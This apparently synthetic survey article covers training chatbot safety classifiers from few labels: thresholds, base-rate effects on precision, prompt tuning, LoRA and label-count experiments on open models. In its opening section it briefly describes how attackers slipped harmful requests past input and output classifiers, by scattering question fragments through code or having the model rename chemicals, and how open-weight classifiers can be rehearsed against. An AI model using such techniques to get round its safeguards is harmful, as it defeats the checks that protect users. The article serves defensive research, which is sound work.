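# Training safety classifiers from very few labelled examples: methods, accuracy and robustness in open models

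## What a safety classifier does and how its errors and labels are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to break a content rule and blocks or flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots use one to check users' messages before they reach the language model, and often another to check the model's answers. Online platforms used similar tools on posts and comments for years before chatbots became common. The language model usually has some training to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model or its classifier allow what it should refuse. A separate classifier gives the operator a second check that it can retrain or replace without changing the language model.

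The best-known safety classifiers were trained on very large labelled datasets. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) reported that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, was trained on hundreds of millions of annotations. They argued instead for a small dataset written for one policy and a classifier that its owner can revise within a day. Researchers have since tried this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and change, with between a handful and a few hundred labelled examples. Some of these classifiers score well on fixed test sets. It is still unclear whether they withstand attackers who adapt to them, and this is hard to determine partly because studies differ in what they count as an error and what they count as a label.

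### From policy to decision

A safety classifier starts from a policy, the written rule that defines which content counts as a violation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) divides the policy into a taxonomy, which lists the categories of risk, and guidelines, which define what is and isn't allowed within each category. Meta released Llama Guard as a guard model, meaning a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) and published for use as a safety classifier. Its taxonomy has six categories of harm, and its guidelines can be quite specific. For instance, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any answer that doesn't point to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

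An input classifier applies the policy to the user's request before the main model answers, and an output classifier applies it to the answer. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it, though one model can do both with a small change in its instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past each type of classifier in an earlier Anthropic system. Some attackers got a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering fragments of it through harmless-looking code. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the output classifier, which was not given the question, could not interpret the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together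 with the answer as the model writes it.

The classifier's job is to turn a text into a number, the score. Llama Guard takes in the policy and the conversation and begins its reply with either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word supplies the score. Mozes and colleagues do much the same with pairs of label words such as "yes" and "no", rescaling the two so that they sum to one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, give the general form. For content C and policy P the model estimates

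score = Pr(C violates P),

and the system flags C when the score is at least τ, the threshold. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text, computes its score directly from those activations.

The operator has to choose the threshold τ, and commonly does so using only harmless texts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines τ as a quantile, the score exceeded by a share α of a set of harmless texts, where α is the tolerable share of false alarms. With 200 texts and α at 5%, ten texts score above τ. Cunningham and colleagues set τ so that their classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The alternative is to look for an acceptable balance of errors on labelled harmful and harmless texts, as *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) does for prompts in Bangla with a development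 set of 348 examples.

A system can do more with a classifier's score than allow or block a prompt. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, the system refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the classifier is too uncertain, and lets the rest through. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a simple input gate, which blocks at one threshold, with a tiered gate that has two. The tiered gate blocks requests that score above the upper threshold and sends those below the lower one straight to the language model. For scores in between, the model writes an answer, and the classifier judges that answer without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues also use stages, mainly to save money. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to an expensive one. Since a flag from the cheap classifier only leads to a second check, its threshold can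 be fairly low.

### Why labels are scarce

A label is a person's judgement that a text does or does not violate the policy. Liu and colleagues at Meta describe how these judgements are made in practice. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these labels need several rounds of correction, and each round takes several weeks. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

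Mozes and colleagues point out that forums have different policies and revise them often (COVID-19 required many new rules), and that people's use of language keeps changing. A dataset collected before a slang term came into use contains no examples of it, and a policy change can make old labels wrong.

Some harms are also so rare that even a large dataset contains few examples. Inan and colleagues had in-house experts label 13,997 prompts for Llama Guard, of which only 89 fell under suicide and self-harm and 166 under guns and illegal weapons. They kept a quarter of the data for evaluation, which would leave about 67 self-harm prompts for training if each category was split in the same proportion.

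A general off-the-shelf classifier may not match the rules a particular service needs. Inan and colleagues criticize older moderation services for each enforcing one fixed policy; Perspective, for example, has no category for self-harm. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), most guard models still work from a fixed taxonomy. *GSPR* (2025) gives academic integrity as an example of a rule that such models may not capture, because a finished essay is harmless almost anywhere except on a school's tutoring service. A classifier can also block what a service exists to provide. In a test on medical questions, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the legitimate clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

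Several newer models take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rule by rewriting the text. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". Shieldstral takes the policy as a yes-or-no question about the content. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) train a small model to interpret policies instead of memorising one, which they describe as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. This approach reduces the need for training labels, but the operator still needs some labels to check that the model interprets the policy as intended and to set the threshold.

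### The measures

Comparing a classifier's decisions with human labels gives four counts: harmful texts flagged (true positives, TP), harmful texts missed (false negatives, FN), harmless texts flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless texts passed (true negatives, TN). The usual performance measures are calculated from these counts or from the scores the classifier bases its decisions on.

| Measure | Definition | Changes with the share of harmful texts? |
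|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | No |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | FP / (FP + TN) | No |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Yes |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Yes |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one | No |
| Recall at 90% precision | Highest recall at any threshold where at least 90% of flags are correct | Yes |
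| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer through | No |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from its strictest to its most lenient setting. An area under the curve of 0.5 means that the scores order texts no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every harmful text scores above every harmless one. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over all false alarm rates, including those no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found jailbreak detectors that had a high area but still missed most attacks of a particular type at a low false alarm rate.

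Recall at 90% precision is a much stricter measure. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, Liu and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.77 but a recall at 90% precision of only 0.05, meaning that the classifier caught one violation in twenty when nine in ten of its flags had to be right. The model reasoned in writing before it gave its label, and that reasoning had already determined the answer, so nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1 and a threshold could do little to separate them. When Liu and colleagues had the model make a first decision, review the evidence and then decide again, the area rose to 0.89 and the recall to 0.59.

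Measures based on scores cannot be calculated for many commercial services, which return only a decision. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guard models, therefore reports recall, false alarm rate and F1.

Attack success rate measures the classifier and the main model together, so a recall of 90% does not imply that 10% of attacks succeed. The main model may refuse some of the requests that the classifier missed, or give useless answers, and an attacker may try the same request many times. The rate also depends on judgements about whether an answer is harmful, which can be poor. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels on two standard sets by hand and concluded that they did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore treated their own recall figures as a measure of attack prompts detected rather than harm prevented.

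### Rare harms and the false alarm rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier correctly flags 900 of the harmful ones, or 90%. The false alarm rate applies to the 999,000 harmless requests. At a rate of 15%, the classifier raises 149,850 false alarms, and its precision is 900 / 150,750, or 0.6%. At 1%, it raises 9,990 false alarms, and its precision is 8.3%. The last column below gives the same classifier's precision on a test set in which half the texts are harmful.

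| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision in traffic | Precision on a half-harmful test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 149,850 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90.0% | 99.99% |

F1 shifts in the same way. With a false alarm rate of 15%, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.88 on the half-harmful test set and about 0.01 in traffic.

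The general formula, for a base rate π (the share of texts that are harmful), is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate).

When π is small, the second term of the denominator dominates. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same argument applies to safety classifiers. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the records of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients) for signs of compromise. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions attacked, its precision was 0.076, or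 about twelve false alerts for every true one. In the published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets.

A false alarm rate also depends on the harmless texts used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of MTK, a published jailbreak detector, to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate was between about 12% and 27%, depending on which of four language models the detector was reading. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that deliberately tricky harmless texts can have the opposite effect, making a classifier look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic. The precision a classifier needs depends on what happens after a flag. The same work gives the example of a bank that calls a customer back before a large transfer, where many false alarms may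 be acceptable.

Companies report rates far below 1% in real use. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Establishing rates this low takes thousands of harmless test texts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the successor system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Both systems guard against a narrow set of grave harms, so a low rate is easier to reach than under a broad policy on, say, harassment.

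### What a small number of examples can leave out

A classifier's label budget is the number of human-labelled examples its builders used to train it, choose among versions of it and set its threshold. The number in a paper's abstract usually includes only the training examples.

The model that builders start from may already have been trained on safety labels. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tunes on only 779 conversations, but starts from Llama Guard and two other guard models that had been through extensive safety training. Training a classifier on the same 779 conversations is harder when starting from a general-purpose model.

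A team can also tune its method on existing datasets for other policies, such as hate speech or harassment, and then apply it to a new policy with a few new labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this multi-distribution few-shot learning. They distinguish it from tuned few-shot learning, in which the builders train on a few examples but use a large labelled validation set to choose prompts or settings. They reserve the word "true" for work that uses only the few examples. Most of the experiments by Mozes and colleagues count as tuned, because their headline figure of 80 training examples leaves out the 500 validation examples they used to pick the best version of each classifier. Perez and colleagues argue that anyone with that many spare labels could have trained on them, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary classifier trained on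 all the labelled examples.

Machine-generated examples make the label count even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues train on synthetic data written to match a policy. Such a training set can be very large but have almost no human labels. The harmless texts used to choose the threshold should also be counted. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 for one setting and around 1,000 for another. These texts are easy to collect because nobody has to find or write anything harmful, but someone still has to confirm that they are harmless.

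### Open models and attackers

"In open models" can mean either that an open-weight model is the classifier or that it is the model the classifier protects. Google's *Agile Classifiers* is an example of the first. It shows developers how to fine-tune Gemma, Google's open-weight model, into a classifier for their own policy with 200 examples. Other open-weight classifiers include gpt-oss-safeguard and the 9-billion-parameter version of CoPE, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) is an example of the second. It checks requests before they reach small language models. It admits requests that match a list of harmless patterns, and rejects the rest if they match a rule against known harmful forms or if Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for jailbreaks, flags them.

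The two often go together, as in the medical test above, where one setup placed a small Llama Guard in front of an open-weight Llama model. A company can run an open-weight classifier on its server and show users only the decisions, but an attacker who knows which model it is can download a copy and practise attacks on it. A classifier around an open-weight main model protects only the service that runs it, because anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the classifier.

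A static attack is finalized before the classifier is built, or without reference to it. Abbasi and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it.

An adaptive attacker knows the classifier exists and revises the attack in response to its decisions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, and only one, for a system named Praetor, included adaptive attackers.

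## Experiments that tune part of a model on 5 to 800 labelled examples

Parameter-efficient tuning adapts a language model by training a small set of added parameters while the rest of the model stays fixed. Two common forms are prompt tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In 2023, researchers at Google used prompt tuning to build classifiers from 80 labelled examples that often matched older classifiers trained on tens of thousands. The same year, another team, also mostly at Google, found that five examples of a new rule were usually too few unless labelled examples from similar rules could supplement them. Both teams got their main results with a large model that Google never released for download. Later experiments on open-weight models show in more detail how accuracy grows with the number of labels.

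### Prompt tuning and LoRA

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts them during training. They start as copies of the vectors for common words, but training can move them anywhere, so the finished "soft prompt" usually doesn't correspond to readable text. If P is the set of added vectors, x a text, y its label and θ the model's own parameters, training looks for the P that minimises

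loss(P) = −Σ log Pr(y | P, x; θ)

over the labelled examples, with θ held fixed. Mozes and colleagues used ten added vectors for most of their tasks. In T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers, which makes 40,960 trained values. In PaLM 62B, which has 62 billion parameters, each has 8,192, which makes 81,920, or about 0.0001% of the model. A company with several policies can therefore run one copy of the model and send a different soft prompt along with each request.

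LoRA changes the matrices inside the model. Each layer multiplies its input by large weight matrices, and LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is usually between 4 and 64. LoRA trains r(d + k) values instead of dk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.39%. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.

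The share of a model's parameters that LoRA trains depends on which matrices it updates. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), LoRA trains 5.6 million parameters in Llama 3.2 1B (0.45%) and 34.4 million in Qwen2.5 14B (0.23%). Training the smaller model took under two hours and less than 5 GB of memory on one graphics card.

Training fewer parameters can help when labels are scarce because it leaves less room for overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples along with the rule. Suppose a training set has 80 comments, and 30 of the 40 insulting ones happen to mention football. A model with billions of adjustable parameters can fit that set by treating football as a sign of insult, and so few examples contain little to correct it. But a model trained on much of the web already represents the difference between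 an insult and a match report, so with most of its parameters frozen, training mainly has to find which existing distinctions fit the policy. Mozes and colleagues mention that fine-tuning whole language models on small datasets can lead to overfitting. The parameter count can't be the full explanation, though, since even 40,960 parameters is about 500 times the number of examples. Training length and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also matter.

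### Eighty examples and a 62-billion-parameter model

Mozes and colleagues tested prompt tuning on seven datasets with 15 annotation schemes, each of which sets the classifier a separate question. Five schemes concern offensive remarks in dialogue. Seven concern comments on a Canadian news site, labelled for hostility, sarcasm, condescension and similar attributes. The other three concern a new set of 150 answers to questions on controversial topics, which experts judged for neutrality, range of perspectives and quality of explanation.

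For most tasks, the team trained on samples of 10 to 2,000 examples and repeated each run three times with different samples. They compared prompt tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts up to 12 labelled examples in the model's input and involves no training. They also compared it with BERT, a much smaller and older language model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on the full training sets (24,000 examples for each of the three dialogue tasks below).

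| Task and measure | PaLM, few-shot prompting | PaLM, 80 examples | PaLM, 2,000 | T5 XXL, 80 | T5 XXL, 2,000 | BERT, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive remark (F1) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Offensive remark written to fool a classifier (F1) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Offensive last turn of a conversation (F1) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
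| Hostile comment (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Dismissive comment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Neutral answer (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 | – | – |

With 80 examples, prompt-tuned PaLM scored higher than few-shot prompting on 12 of the 15 schemes. The exceptions were plain offensive remarks, dismissive comments and the general label "unhealthy". But few-shot prompting used at most 12 examples, because neither PaLM nor T5 could fit 80 in its input, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra labels and not from training. PaLM improved further on all 12 schemes where the team also tried 2,000 examples, and on dismissive comments it needed more than 80 to match BERT.

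Of these experiments, the one in the table's second row comes closest to testing robustness. The crowdworkers who wrote its dataset had to produce offensive sentences that an existing classifier would pass as safe. PaLM's F1 on these sentences was 0.77 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. However, the writers were trying to get past a different classifier, so the attack did not adapt to PaLM, and PaLM's training and test examples came from the same group of attempts. An operator facing a new attack would usually have no such examples to train on.

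The results for T5 XXL matter more for open models, because its weights are public and PaLM's are not. With 80 examples, T5 XXL failed on the dialogue tasks and was close to chance on the news comments. It mostly predicted "harmless", the majority class in these datasets. With 2,000 examples, it matched PaLM on the adversarial remarks but remained poor on multi-turn conversations, with an F1 between 0.20 and 0.48. Mozes and colleagues inferred that larger models need fewer examples. However, they compared only two models, which also differ in architecture and training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of those differences.

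T5 did much better on the answers to controversial questions, where 80 examples gave an AUC of 0.94 for range of perspectives and 0.96 for neutrality. The team suggested that this task might be easier or its labels cleaner. Three experts labelled every answer and agreed more often than crowdworkers usually do on toxicity. The team trained these soft prompts for a fixed 1,000 steps, whereas on the other datasets it used 500 validation examples to pick the best version. However, the scores come from at most 70 test answers, because 80 of the 150 were used for training.

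Obtaining the 80 labels also took more work than labelling 80 comments. Half of each training sample was positive, but most of the attributes are rare in the news comments. Only 2.6% of the training comments are hostile, so someone starting from unlabelled comments would have to read about 1,500 at random to find 40 hostile ones. A team can avoid most of that work by writing the violations itself or searching for likely ones, but those examples may be more obvious than the ones in real traffic.

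### Two hundred examples and a 2-billion-parameter open model

Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) is a programming tutorial that applies the approach to Gemma 2B, an open-weight model, using LoRA with rank 4. The training data is 800 examples from ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. The tutorial makes four passes through these examples, each taking around five minutes on a free online notebook.

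| Training examples | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 800 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The result with 200 examples was slightly above the best score on a public leaderboard for the dataset in February 2024. Adding 600 labels raised F1 only a little but raised AUC by 0.10, so the larger training set mostly improved how the classifier ranked comments. An operator would notice this improvement when moving the threshold.

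The F1 figures are less impressive than they look because the tutorial's code counts a comment as hateful if the annotators' score is at or above the dataset's median. At least half the comments are therefore labelled hateful, and a classifier that flagged every comment would have an F1 of at least 0.67. The test set is also small, at about 200 comments, so an AUC of 0.78 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 or 0.07 either way. Google reports one figure for each training size, with no spread across repeated runs. The tutorial shows that someone with a few hundred labels and no special hardware can train a useful classifier, but it gives little evidence of how well that classifier would work on another forum or where hate speech is rare.

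### Five examples of a new rule

The experiments above apply to builders who can draw a balanced sample of violations. But when a new slur or kind of attack appears, a company may have only the few cases that users happened to report. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They assumed that a classifier has plenty of training data for n existing rules but only five randomly drawn examples for rule n + 1.

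They simulated it by leaving out one rule at a time. For each test, they fine-tuned PaLM 62B on the data for all the other rules, gave it five examples of the missing rule, and measured its accuracy on that rule alone. They did this on two datasets. Social Chemistry 101 contains everyday situations and actions, which the model must grade from "very bad" to "very good". Its five rules are areas of morality, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The toxicity dataset contains Wikipedia comments labelled for five rules, including threats, insults and identity-based hate.

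The remedy they propose is called DAPT, for data-augmented prompt tuning. It has three steps:

1. Compare the five new examples with the labelled examples of the existing rules.
2. Take the 100 most similar existing examples, with their labels, and add them to the five.
3. Train a soft prompt on the 105 examples, starting from the model already fine-tuned on the other rules.

The team tried several ways of measuring similarity. The simplest, labelled "cosine" below, counts the words that two texts share, excluding very common ones. Another, called ReCross, compares vectors from a model trained to represent the meaning of sentences. One of the five examples for the harm rule describes a man whose snoring threatens his marriage. The examples added to it include one, taken from a different rule, about a man whose drinking threatens his wife.

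On Social Chemistry, five examples alone hardly helped. The table gives average F1 in percent.

| Rule left out | No examples | Prompt tuning, 5 examples | LoRA, 5 examples | Prompt tuning, 5 + 100 random | Full fine-tuning, 5 + 100 similar (cosine) | DAPT, 5 + 100 similar (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 31.0 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Fairness | 24.5 | 25.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 37.3 |
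| Betrayal | 23.2 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 36.8 |
| Degradation | 16.5 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| Authority | 19.2 | 19.8 | 21.3 | 20.1 | 29.3 | 36.1 |

Prompt tuning on five examples gained less than one point on every rule. Few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought prompting (where the model reasons in writing before answering) and automatically generated prompts did about as badly. LoRA was the best of the five-example methods, but it gained more than three points only on the degradation rule.

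The column with random additions controls for the number of examples, since a soft prompt might just need about 100 examples of any kind. Random examples from the existing rules added at most 3.1 points over the untouched model, while similar examples added 7.4 to 21.7, so most of DAPT's gain comes from choosing similar examples.

The last two columns are also a fairly direct test of whether training fewer parameters helps. Both methods start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same 105 examples, but full fine-tuning adjusts all 62 billion parameters and DAPT adjusts about 50,000. DAPT scored between 2.5 and 9.7 points higher. The comparison is reasonably fair because the team chose each method's learning rate on validation data, though this means they used labels beyond the five.

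On toxicity the five-example methods had more success. The table gives the AUC.

| Rule left out | No examples | Full fine-tuning, 5 examples | Prompt tuning, 5 examples | LoRA, 5 examples | DAPT (ReCross) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Obscene | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
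| Identity hate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In Balashankar and colleagues' five-example experiments, prompt tuning raised the AUC on toxicity by 0.02 to 0.08 and LoRA raised it by 0.03 to 0.09, while full fine-tuning had no effect. They write that none of the methods improved on the untouched model, which is roughly true of Social Chemistry but not of toxicity. So five examples can help somewhat when the model has already learned closely related rules and training leaves most of it unchanged.

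DAPT raised the AUC for threats from 0.71 to 0.91, even though the threat label has a correlation of at most 0.16 with any other rule. Overlap between the toxicity rules is therefore unlikely to explain that gain, though it may have helped with insults and obscene comments, whose labels have a correlation of 0.74. The model fine-tuned on the existing rules had an AUC of only 0.81 on those rules, despite having tens of thousands of training examples for them. It would be surprising if five examples and 100 borrowed ones really produced a better classifier for a new rule. The two figures come from different test comments, which may explain part of the gap.

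The team also tested DAPT with five badly chosen examples, because an operator can't choose which violations come to light first. When they picked the five closest to the existing rules, plain prompt tuning reduced F1 on the harm rule from the untuned model's 31.0 to 9.0. With DAPT's borrowed examples, the score was 32.7, which is above the untuned model's but almost six points below DAPT's result with random examples.

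The absolute scores on Social Chemistry are low, partly because choosing among five grades is harder than deciding between safe and unsafe. The best is 38.4%, and a classifier trained on all five rules reached only 53.2%. On the harm rule, DAPT recovered about a third of the gap between no examples and full training. A company could hardly rely on such a classifier to block content automatically, but it might use the scores to decide which cases people should review first.

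These classifiers also depend on far more than five labels. The team fine-tuned the starting model on up to 15,000 examples from each of the other four Social Chemistry rules, or up to 60,000 in total, and on about 100,000 toxicity comments. Perez and colleagues call this setting multi-distribution few-shot learning. It fits a large platform that has enforced content rules for years and needs to add a new one quickly, but not a small forum writing its first policy.

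### When a new rule resembles the old ones

Some newer guard models handle new kinds of harm without any examples of them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its guard model generalised to unsafe prompts on four randomly selected risk topics even when all examples on those topics were removed from its training data, which came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of labelled prompts. The model's task was easier than the ones Balashankar and colleagues set, because it made the same safe-or-unsafe decision for every topic and didn't have to identify which rule a prompt broke. Requests for help with violence probably resemble requests for help with other crimes closely enough for a model to recognise them as unsafe without training on examples of them. A tutoring service that wants to block requests for finished essays would need labelled examples more,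 because those requests have much less in common with the usual safety data.

The guard model in *Shieldstral* shows how such transfer can look better than it is. LoRA tuning on public safety datasets raised the 3-billion-parameter model's F1 from zero to 61.1% on a taxonomy of harms that was absent from its training data. The untuned model flagged nothing, so its accuracy of 37.8% implies that about 62% of the test texts were violations. A classifier that flagged every text would therefore have had an F1 of about 77%. The tuned model had learned to flag some texts, but its F1 alone doesn't establish that it could separate violations from harmless texts under the new taxonomy.

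### Label counts on open-weight models since 2025

Most of the 2023 experiments used PaLM, but newer studies have measured the effect of label counts on models that anyone can run. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, fine-tuned XLM-T, an open-weight model trained on social media posts in many languages, to detect hate speech in eight languages. They tested 12 training set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also tried a method very close to DAPT, in which they searched a pool of about 266,000 labelled texts in other languages for those most similar to the training examples and added between 20 and 20,000 of them.

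The table gives macro-F1 scores, in percent, for six of the languages. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Language | 20 labels | 50 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 20 labels + 200 similar texts | 2,000 labels + 200 similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 55.4 | 72.2 | 81.6 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 88.0 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 61.9 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 81.1 | 59.7 | 80.5 |
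| Italian | 54.3 | 65.7 | 72.8 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 78.4 |
| German | 45.0 | 57.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| Hindi | 46.9 | 46.9 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| French | 47.3 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 53.1 |

In the first four languages, most of the improvement came with the first 200 labels. The Hindi score was identical at 20 and 50 labels, probably because the classifier was calling every text harmless. The French score barely improved, even with 2,000 labels. A team can't assume from results on another dataset that 200 labels will be enough. It can find out only by plotting the score against the number of labels for its own policy.

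With only 20 labels in Italian or German, adding similar texts from other languages helped about as much as 30 extra labels. With 2,000 labels, the added texts made little difference in most languages, though German still gained five points. Adding more texts sometimes lowered the score. With 500 Spanish labels, 20,000 added texts reduced it from 77.1 to 67.7. Ghorbanpour and colleagues also used 500 validation examples per language throughout, so the results in the "20 labels" column relied on about 520 labelled examples.

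*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) reports a learning curve with fewer points, for chatbot requests and answers rather than social media posts. It compares DeBERTa-v3, a small open-weight model, after training on 200 examples, 2,000 examples and a full dataset. Performance levelled off at around 2,000 examples, and an early trial with 20,000 gave no significant improvement. The plateau might reflect the limits of a small model or noise in the labels as much as the difficulty of the task.

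*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) tested whether a language model is needed at all by comparing LoRA with logistic regression on word and letter counts, a decades-old method that runs in under a millisecond. The task was to sort one person's email into types, with 50 to 587 labels, so the results carry over to content safety only by analogy. But the study was unusually strict. Lucca recorded his hypotheses before training (at first in a private repository), kept a fixed test set of 135 emails, and counted the validation examples as part of the label budget.

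With 50 labels, a LoRA-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters classified about 49% of the test emails correctly. Logistic regression got 68% right, and always guessing the most common type would have given 59%. The two methods were close at 100 labels, and the tuned model was ahead by 78.5% to 75.2% at 400. With all 587 labels, its lead shrank to less than a point, while a 4-billion-parameter model led logistic regression by 3.3 points. Each test email counts for 0.74 points, so these leads amount to a few emails and are within the margin of error of around 7 points either way. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needs a reply, logistic regression had the higher average at every label count.

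The language models did better on rare categories. The training pool had only eight spam emails and seven offers, and logistic regression never predicted either type. The tuned models identified some of the spam, but not consistently across runs, and the test set had only two spam emails. Safety classifiers deal mostly with rare categories, so this possible advantage may matter more for them than overall accuracy. It would still be sensible to train a logistic regression before tuning a safety classifier on the same few hundred labels. Lucca suggests waiting until every category has at least 15 training examples before trying LoRA again.

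### Training settings and unfamiliar prompts

LoRA's results also depend on the learning rate, and finding a good one takes labels. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models with 400 million parameters to separate safe from unsafe prompts. They used 29,095 training examples, far more than a few-label project would have. With conventional learning rates, the better model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts) of 84.6% with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA. After the team searched for the best rate for each method, the scores were nearly equal, at 84.1% for full fine-tuning and 84.4% for LoRA.

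During that search, LoRA's accuracy on the validation data fell from about 87% at the best learning rate to 68% at a rate twenty times as high. Full fine-tuning varied by less than four points over a similar range. LoRA's results also differed more between random seeds at the conventional rate, and choosing a better rate reduced that spread by two thirds. The search used around 1,400 labelled validation prompts. A team with 80 labels has to either use a learning rate from another project, which may not suit its data, or set aside some of its training examples to test the rate.

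Alderete and colleagues found another way to improve LoRA without more human labels. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write a one-sentence reason for each label, then trained the small model to produce the label followed by the reason. This raised accuracy by four points. Sentences of the same length with no real content did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the reasons. The team tried the method only on thousands of examples, so it is unknown whether it works with 80.

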